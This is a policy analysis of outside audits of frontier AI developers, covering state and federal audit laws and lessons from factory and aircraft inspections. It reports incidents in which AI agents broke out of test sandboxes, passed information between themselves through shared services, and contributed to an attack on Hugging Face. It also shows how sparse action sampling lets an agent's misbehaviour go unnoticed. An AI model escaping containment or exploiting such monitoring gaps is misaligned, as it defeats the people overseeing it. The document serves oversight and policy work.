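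There is no known evidence that, before these incidents, any outside review had examined how developers contain models under test, though a company may have commissioned a confidential check.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the closest published work to a test of whether AI agents can get out. It was a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and covered the closely related risk of agents operating without their developer's permission. METR (2026) also reports that one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring of agents from the inside, but this tested whether the company would notice an agent's misbehaviour rather than whether the agent could get out.

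Before the Hugging Face attack, METR had already given examples of agents overstepping their limits, including by breaking out of sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run them. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. After the attack, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

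Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic did not yet know about the incident, so it could not have disclosed it in answer to METR's questions. A reviewer would have had to search the transcripts or test the environment independently to find it.

Some of these failures look fairly easy to find. An auditor could have tried to open an outside web page from the partner's supposedly isolated environment. In OpenAI's case, the auditor could have listed every service the agents shared and checked whether one agent could leave information there for another. That check would have taken more imagination, because the software store had a legitimate purpose and was not designed to keep its users apart.

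Apollo Research pointed out that pre-release tests would not have helped in OpenAI's case. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Outside testers need checking as well. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, but has since stopped doing so. An outside partner also built Anthropic's faulty tests. An audit of a developer should therefore cover the environments its partners run.

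### More access, less to publish

In November 2026 METR published its first reviews of Anthropic with much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious, so a company that recognises too late that its models have crossed it loses time to prepare.

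The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. But to avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions are a particular loss to readers who might have interpreted it differently from METR.

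| Review | What the reviewers could use | Developer's power over the text | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal material, staff interviews | Some of Anthropic's answers stayed confidential | Technical details; METR judged the redactions reasonable |
| Wijk and colleagues on the OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Most of the 100 or more verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning; OpenAI allowed 30 |
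| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of model access, company data, one interview | Could review and edit | Underlying company data |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Nothing cut from the review; examples withheld from the public risk report |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

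Wider access informs the reviewer, but not necessarily anyone else. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing the evidence is more urgent than verifying companies' claims, which Cotra considers too vague to prove or disprove. If outside scientists can see the evidence, they can check a reviewer's judgement, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer. Cotra works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, but writes here in a personal capacity.

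Confidentiality is a good reason to redact a training method, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often monitoring failed. A developer could often publish the number of failures, their severity and how long it took to notice them without explaining how to cause another failure. A hospital or an investor could do more with those three figures than with a statement that the overall risk is low.

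## Do audits reduce harm in other industries?

The published reviews of frontier AI developers are too few and too recent to show whether audits prevent harm. Other industries have used outside inspectors for decades, and some count injuries carefully enough for researchers to test whether inspections reduce them.

### Safer already, or safer afterwards?

Suppose certified factories have fewer injuries than other factories. Researchers call this a treatment effect if certification made the factories safer, and a selection effect if safe factories were more likely to apply. A buyer can use the certificate in either case, because certified suppliers are safer. But a government considering compulsory certification needs evidence of a treatment effect, because if selection explains the whole difference, requiring certification will not make careless factories safer.

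A study can separate the two effects by following certified and uncertified factories over time. Suppose certified factories averaged 10 injuries a year before certification and 6 afterwards, while similar uncertified factories went from 12 to 10 over the same years. Comparing only the later figures would overstate the effect of certification, at 40%, because the certified factories had two fewer injuries a year to begin with. Injuries also fell at the uncertified factories, so the "difference-in-differences" method subtracts their fall of 2 from the certified factories' fall of 4, leaving 2. Without certification, the certified factories would have had about 8 injuries a year, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 2 in 8, or 25%.

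The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without certification. To make this more plausible, researchers often use propensity score matching, which pairs each certified site with uncertified ones that seemed about equally likely to apply. Matching can account only for differences recorded in the data. If a new manager applies for a certificate and also replaces the old machines, the estimated effect of certification may include the effect of the new machines.

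### Workplace safety certificates

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required an organisation to have certain procedures but did not set a maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces from 1995 to 2016, and used matching and difference-in-differences.

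One study of workplace safety certification found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones (a selection effect). It estimated that certification then reduced total cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24% (a treatment effect).

Martin Cottam, chair of the ISO committee on workplace safety, gives more detail about an earlier draft of the study in *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast from LRQA, which sells certification. The researchers obtained records of just over 1,300 US certifications from ten certifiers. The injury data came from a yearly survey of nearly 230,000 workplaces, which private employers are legally required to answer. In that draft, each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a workplace would seek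 certification in the next two years by 21%, and each case serious enough to cause lost working time lowered them by 36%.

This is good evidence that a process standard can accompany reductions in harm. It has limits, several of which Cottam points out. It covers only the United States and a standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Two smaller Spanish studies found the opposite selection effect, with the more accident-prone organisations seeking certification, so a certificate may not indicate a good past record everywhere. The draft's estimate for the most severe injuries was also imprecise, and the frontier AI harms that worry people most are severe and rare.

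The 20% also combines the effect of the new procedures with that of the outside auditor. A workplace that adopted the same procedures without hiring a certifier might have improved just as much. A closer test of outside auditing alone came in 2005, when the US chemical industry's Responsible Care safety programme made third-party certification compulsory. Accidents at participating plants did not fall by a statistically significant amount compared with similar plants outside the programme. A modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to credit auditors with the whole 20%.

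Other research broadly favours certified safety systems but doesn't explain why they work. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reviewed 19 studies that used objective measures. Several found significantly lower accident rates at certified organisations, but the studies disagreed about which parts of a safety system mattered most. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified US manufacturers and found that safety improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose operations often have both traits.

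### What makes an auditor record more violations

Auditors can prevent harm only if they notice problems and write them down. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety. They recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

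The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. The auditing company assigned its staff mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely to have sent its toughest auditors to the worst factories.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
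| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses instead of two | About one more per audit |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Neither a graduate degree nor arriving unannounced made a significant difference. The training courses taught specific skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, which may be why they helped when general education did not.

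Short and colleagues had no independent record of the violations at each factory, so they could not tell how many the auditors missed or whether higher counts were more accurate. They also did not measure injuries. Auditors recorded 2.8 fewer violations at a factory's fourth audit than at its first, which may mean that the factory fixed its problems or that it learned to hide them.

The 8% difference for who pays the auditor looks small beside the Gujarat experiment, in which new rules on hiring, pay and re-checks cut false passes by 80%. But the studies measured different things, and the factories in the 8% study had less power over their auditors than the Gujarat plants did, because buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. An AI developer that both chooses and pays its auditor has more opportunity to find a lenient one, so 8% is probably a poor guide to the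 bias in AI audits.

### Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,130 people, most of them garment workers. It was built without proper approvals on the site of a former pond, originally as six floors of shops and offices. The owner later added floors, and garment factories moved in, although the structure could not bear the weight and vibration of their machines and generators.

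Auditors had been inside the building. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) uses court records to trace what the Canadian retailer Loblaw knew about its supplier New Wave, which had several factories there. Loblaw had hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to check suppliers against its code of conduct. The factory paid $1,200 for the basic audit. Bureau Veritas offered to check the building's construction and structural integrity as well for another $2,000, but Loblaw chose the basic audit.

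Bureau Veritas audited New Wave in 2011 and 2012 and recorded 30 violations, including a missing factory licence, which it rated at its second-highest risk level. Its 2011 report noted that a seventh storey was under construction and included photographs. Neither company followed up on the violations. After the collapse, Loblaw's chairman admitted that its audits did not cover structural integrity.

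Other audits in the building also left out its structure. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* reports that the German company TÜV Rheinland audited another factory there, Phantom Apparel, a few months before the collapse. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*, TÜV Rheinland said nobody had asked it to inspect the structure. Both accounts come from groups involved in a formal complaint against TÜV Rheinland, but the company's own defence confirms that its audit did not cover the structure.

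The danger was well known. The collapse of a garment factory killed 65 workers in 2005, and the collapse of another building killed 22 in 2006. In 2010, unions and campaign groups drew up a list of safety demands for foreign buyers. The first was that buyers press for a review of every multi-storey building housing garment factories. An auditor who started from how garment workers had recently died, rather than from the buyer's code, would have made the building one of the first things to check.

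A wider audit might not have been enough, because Loblaw ignored the violations its narrow audit found. Asking about the missing licence might have led someone to discover that the building had no approval for industrial use. Loblaw could have insisted on an answer, because its orders made up about half of New Wave's work. The day before the collapse, cracks appeared in the columns and officials ordered everyone out, but managers then told workers to return.

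Audits can also miss hazards they are meant to check. In 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of people, some of whom were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. An auditor had certified the factory only weeks earlier to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Short and colleagues call the locked exits and barred windows clear violations of the standard. A longer checklist would not have helped, because these hazards were already within the audit's scope.

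After the Rana Plaza factory collapse, unions and clothing companies signed the Bangladesh Accord, an enforceable agreement that included structural inspections of buildings but did not cover boilers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* reports that the Accord began a pilot programme on boiler safety only after a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory, which TÜV Rheinland had inspected.

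### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most outsiders, but they work for the company that makes it. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this is closer to first-party review than to an independent audit.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a new piece of flight-control software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

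The Department of Transportation's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that employees acting for the FAA were independent enough.

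*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report written by the committee's Democratic staff, says that some of those employees raised important concerns inside Boeing but did not adequately inform the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, without passing them on to the FAA. That employee needed a direct route to the regulator and protection for using it, which better technical training would not have provided.

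Investigators had seen this conflict of interest before in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. A settlement between Boeing and the FAA that took effect in 2016 barred the unit's two most senior people from advocating for the company. In a later survey, 54% of staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately.

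The FAA had delegated checks for decades, and the watchdog describes the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. The process failed when Boeing added something new to a familiar product. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the watchdog found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. The watchdog still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed products.

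Good Morning America quotes the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". An AI system could also be unsafe even if an auditor correctly found that its developer had met every requirement in a standard written for earlier models.

### What the public expects and what the auditor promises

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to do. A shopper who hears that a retailer regularly inspects its factories may assume that the buildings are sound. Bureau Veritas had agreed only to check New Wave against codes of conduct, labour and safety laws, and industry standards.

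Canadian courts based the auditor's legal duty on what it had agreed to do, not on what the public expected. Survivors and relatives of those who died at Rana Plaza sued Loblaw and the auditor, Bureau Veritas, but an Ontario court dismissed the case in 2017 and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2018. According to Law Times, the appeal court found that the auditor owed the victims no duty to check the building's structure because it had not undertaken to do so. The court accepted that an auditor might owe some duties to people outside the contract, but only within the scope of the work it had taken on.

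A sensible reason for this rule is that an auditor who charges $1,200 to check a factory against a code of conduct cannot also insure the building. If courts made auditors do so, they would charge much more or stop offering audits. But the garment workers had no say in the contract and no access to the report. The retailer chose the narrow audit, benefited from the reassurance it gave customers, and bore little of the risk.

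An article from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre proposes contracts that would let workers claim damages when an audit fails to identify relevant safety risks. This would give auditors a stronger reason to be thorough. Such a contract would settle the dispute over Rana Plaza only if it specified whether the building's structure was a relevant risk.

A cheaper remedy would be for auditors to state the main omissions on the first page of the report. Loblaw would have found it hard to overlook the sentence "We did not check whether this building is safe to work in." The triage tool's auditor could write, "We did not test the tool on patients who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language." Hospitals would then know what they still had to check, and the developer might decide to pay for the missing test.

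### Which conditions can AI audits meet?

Viswanathan and colleagues could detect a 20% fall because workplace injuries are common and employers have to report them. Some AI harms, such as the critical illnesses that triage tools miss, are nearly as easy to count if hospitals also follow up patients with low scores.

Serious incidents at frontier developers are much too rare for researchers to measure the effect of audits by comparing incident rates before and after. Suppose all the developers together have one incident a year, and audits cut the rate by 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 350 years of data from before the audits (about 350 incidents) and another 350 years from after them (about 280 incidents).

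Counting smaller failures is more practical. If developers logged 350 cases a year in which an AI agent broke out of its test environment, one year of data before the audits and one after could be enough to detect a change. The logging would have to start well before the audits, because staff who look harder will find more failures even if the systems are getting safer. Fewer small escapes would not prove that a catastrophe had become less likely.

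Rana Plaza's auditors could have learned from earlier building collapses which hazard to look for. AI auditors can also study past incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face gives them reason to check test environments. But a new model may fail in ways that earlier models haven't, so auditors should reserve some time for hazards that past incidents don't include. Boeing's experience suggests that auditors should first ask what is new in the latest version and whether anyone outside the company understands it.

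Someone must also act on what the auditor finds. Loblaw had enough buying power to demand repairs but didn't use it. A single hospital has far less influence over the developer of a large language model. A regulator, a very large customer or an insurer would have to press frontier developers to act, with a deadline for each serious finding and a known penalty for missing it.

Research on supply chains supports giving AI auditors practical training and replacing some of the team between audits. Both are harder in AI, because a course on attacking last year's models may be out of date and new auditors are slow to learn how a developer works. Keeping one experienced member while changing the others would preserve some of that knowledge, though Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded fewer violations even when only one member had been to the factory before.

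Speed is the hardest condition to meet. A factory building lasts for decades, so its owner can repair a fault and an inspector can check the repair a year later. A developer may have replaced its model by then. Findings about its procedures stay relevant longer, and the OHSAS study shows that a process standard can work. But workplaces with frequent injuries regularly learn what their procedures have missed. A developer whose worst failures have not happened yet has far less of this evidence, so it would be unwise to expect the same 20% improvement from the same kind of certificate.

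## Which laws require audits of frontier developers?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in January 2028. California and New York make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither state requires them to have a yearly audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits nationwide and override the Illinois law.

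### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* adds that developers need not be based in Illinois, because the law applies even if only part of their work on a frontier model takes place there. If a Chicago hospital used the triage tool, the law would probably apply to the company that trained the underlying language model, but not to the smaller company that built the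 tool.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own frontier AI framework, which must cover subjects including cybersecurity, outside evaluation and the risks of models the company uses only in-house.

According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the auditor in Illinois may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. A missing report should be easy to notice, unlike in New York City, where an employer can claim that its hiring tool is exempt. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

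Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, their level of moderate assurance, costs at least $1 million. If the attorney general treated a skipped audit as one violation, a developer could pay less for skipping its first audit than for an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies more than the fine.

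### Keeping a promise and limiting a risk

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review a random 1% of its AI agents' actions within a week. The auditor checks the records, finds that staff did so every week, and reports full compliance.

Suppose an agent takes 50 suspicious actions while breaking into another company's systems. The chance that the 1% sample includes none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Even if a reviewer sees one, the agent may have finished days earlier. The developer's promise is therefore too weak to limit the risk, even when the developer keeps it.

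Illinois requires only a compliance audit of AI developers, not an assessment of whether their safety measures are adequate. If a developer's staff are supposed to review 1% of a model's actions, for example, the auditor checks whether they did, but not whether 1% is enough. A developer could therefore receive a clean report for an unsafe model.

Auditing whether a company keeps its published commitments is much easier than auditing whether those commitments are adequate. Auditors can check the company's records against what it promised in writing, and two competent auditors should usually agree. A clean report is also useful to a hospital or an investor because it shows that the company does what it publishes. Judging adequacy requires deciding how much risk the public should bear, and an auditor has no obvious authority to decide that.

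### California and Virginia

California has started by regulating auditors, with two laws signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess AI developers. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and only those on it may sell AI audits.

Registration is a weaker safeguard than a licence because it does not show that an auditor is competent. But it lets officials find the firms that do audits and ask about their work.

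An earlier version of SB 813 would have given certified developers legal protection if someone sued them over harm from their AI. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification without a law requiring it. For example, a developer with a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit has an expected loss of $10 million a year. A certificate that halved that chance would be worth $5 million a year, far more than a basic audit costs.

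The certificate would be worth the same $5 million even from the most lenient IVO in the market, so the protection could have encouraged developers to seek out lenient IVOs. People harmed by a badly checked system would then also have had a weaker claim in court. The enacted law omits the protection and only begins the work of writing standards. Those standards would have to come first anyway, because a court cannot sensibly give weight to a certificate before anyone has agreed what it means.

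Virginia is studying whether to license IVOs, under HB 797. California also has a further proposal, the Assure Act, which is not law.

### The FRONTIER Act, tier by tier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would all have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government within 72 hours about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights. Larger companies would have further duties, and "very large" developers would also have to meet the requirements for "large" ones.

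| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable? |
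| Who answers it | An independent third party | A third party with demonstrated competence | A federally licensed IVO |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation for each day | $1 million per violation for each day |

The federal bill counts what a company spends as well as what it earns, so it would cover developers that the Illinois law does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on training but earned only $60 million over three years, for example, would need an audit only under the federal bill.

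A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Act might not cover that model until Congress amended it.

### The yearly compliance audit

The auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and would describe and explain any material deviation. The auditor would also examine the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real power to carry it out.

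Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems, but the developer could forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. As in Illinois, publication would follow within 30 days.

Two provisions make this audit stronger than the one in Illinois. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass by promising almost nothing. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would also have to publish a justification within 30 days, though it could still raise a safety limit after a model exceeded it.

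A large developer that went a full year without the required audit could owe up to $365 million in penalties.

### Continuous assessment by an IVO

Very large developers would also need an IVO to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This assessment would cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

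To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete.

The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not veto an unfavourable one, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion on whether that response was enough. If new evidence undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

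The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, which was the purpose of the re-checks in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment also assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, but the bill does neither for IVOs. Regulations on conflicts of interest could make up for some of this, but the developer would still choose its own IVO.

The bill sets no penalty for a developer that rejects the IVO's recommendations, though regulations could require some corrections. Without such regulations, a developer could receive a critical report every six months and respond to each one on time while changing very little.

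The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO broad protection from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused them. SB 813 once proposed to shield the developer instead. One argument for protecting IVOs is that a firm that earns a few million dollars from an assessment could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But an IVO that was merely careless would owe victims nothing, and its main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence.

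### What would count as acceptable?

Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the language model in the triage tool led 200 hospitals to miss one critically ill patient each, the risk would probably not count as catastrophic, because those would be 200 separate incidents.

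Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion, and the worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss equals the benefits if the accident has a 5% chance of happening, so the model passes at 1%, where the expected loss is $10 billion, and fails at 6%, where it is $60 billion.

No current method can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such an accident from a 6% chance. METR's reviewers could say the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but they lacked the evidence to put a precise number on it. The benefits are also hard to estimate, and the developer, who will know the most about them, has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

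Even if the figures were exact, many people would object that the model passes despite a 1 in 100 chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident, whose victims might never have used the model or benefited from it. Defenders of the test can reply that medicine regulators also weigh benefits against harms, and that a written test at least lets people debate the trade-off openly. A fixed limit on the probability of the worst accidents, regardless of the benefits, would better answer the objection about victims, but compliance would be just as hard to measure.

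Khan (2026) makes a related criticism in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, arguing that the third-party audits in a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June depend on methods that do not exist yet. Under the FRONTIER Act, this problem could prevent assessments from starting. The deadline for very large developers would be one year after the government first licensed an IVO with room for new clients. If no applicant had adequate methods, an honest Under Secretary would not license any of them, and the one-year period would never begin.

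### Who can stop a model?

An IVO could not itself block a model. If it found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or internal use.

The first step would be a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who did so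 wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. A developer might therefore lose the use of its main product for 45 days based on one official's preliminary judgement. The bill defines "imminent" risk as "present or impending", which is loose enough that a future Secretary might apply it to almost any serious risk.

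Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government much less power. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

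Court review would protect against abuse. The government is a large customer for AI and may have political quarrels with particular companies, so a judge should probably look at the evidence before a suspension lasts for weeks. US judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours when the evidence is ready, which eases the usual worry about delay. A month-long lawsuit would have been useless against the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked within three days. A provisional order that expired after a week unless a judge extended it would keep most of the speed of the FRONTIER Act and most of the protection in Anthropic's draft.

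The licence is harder to compromise on. If evaluators didn't need one, new evaluators could enter the market quickly, but developers, including Anthropic, could also hire whichever evaluator was least thorough.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who informally pressed a company to withdraw a model for that reason would be acting outside the law.

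### Overriding the states

The federal bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements that AI developers publish information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets.

Other state laws would remain in force. New York City could still require audits of hiring tools, because its law applies to the employers who use them. California's registry might also stand, since it puts the duty on auditors, not developers, though the wording leaves that open to challenge in court.

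An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but wanted narrower limits on state law and somewhat stronger federal powers before Congress passed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

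The July bill addresses part of this criticism by listing the areas that states must leave alone. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft would have restricted the states for only three years, while the override in the July bill has no end date. States could therefore permanently lose the power to try stricter audits before anyone knows whether the federal audits work.

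The override could also delay the first compulsory audits. If the president signed the same text on 1 July 2027, the Illinois requirement would lapse before it began in January 2028, and large developers would have until July 2028 to hire a federal auditor. The Under Secretary's rules for IVOs would be due in late December 2027. If the first licence took another six months, very large developers would not need an IVO until the middle of 2029. A clause keeping state audits in force until the federal ones began would prevent this delay.

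### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In August, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee session in September to amend the FRONTIER Act and vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). After the attack on Hugging Face, he wanted to add language on containing models. This would be useful, since earlier outside reviews seem to have left containment out.

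In early September, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Interest in the subject was growing. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes proposals from both parties as lawmakers worried about developers losing control of their models. However, if this Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

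### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters of audit laws mainly argue that outsiders should also check developers' safety claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from transparency to independent verification. Under a transparency law, a developer can publish an impressive framework, but outsiders have few ways to check whether its staff follow it.

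In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, the law's chief sponsor in the Illinois Senate, argues for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This is a reasonable answer to people who want to wait for proof that audits work, because serious incidents at frontier developers are too rare to provide that proof in time. However, her argument does not show that a compliance audit would prevent such a catastrophe.

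Obernolte and the other sponsors of the federal bill also want one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. This argument has some force for audits, because three states with slightly different requirements could make a developer pay for three overlapping audits and publish three reports that readers would struggle to compare. So far, however, the three state laws are very similar apart from the audit, as DLA Piper observes.

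Nat Purser of AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower override in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but would still like some improvements to the text.

### Cost and barriers to entry

The audit requirement remains contentious among some industry groups, according to FMG Law. The cost of a basic audit is a weak objection for the developers these laws cover. An AAL-1 audit would cost $600,000 at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, which is 0.12% of the revenue at which the Illinois requirement begins.

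A $600,000 audit would take a larger share of revenue, 3.6%, at a company that only just reaches the federal threshold, with revenue of about $17 million a year. But that company would be spending at least $333 million a year on AI development, and the audit would add less than 0.2%. Staff time and delayed releases could easily cost more than the auditor's fee, and they are harder to estimate.

Barriers to entry are a more serious problem among auditors. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and strict licensing requirements could leave very large developers with one or two to choose from. Requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry might also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, depending on how the Under Secretary treats former employees and evaluators whose donors hold shares in a developer. An IVO with no competitors could charge high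 fees, and the government would hesitate to revoke its licence.

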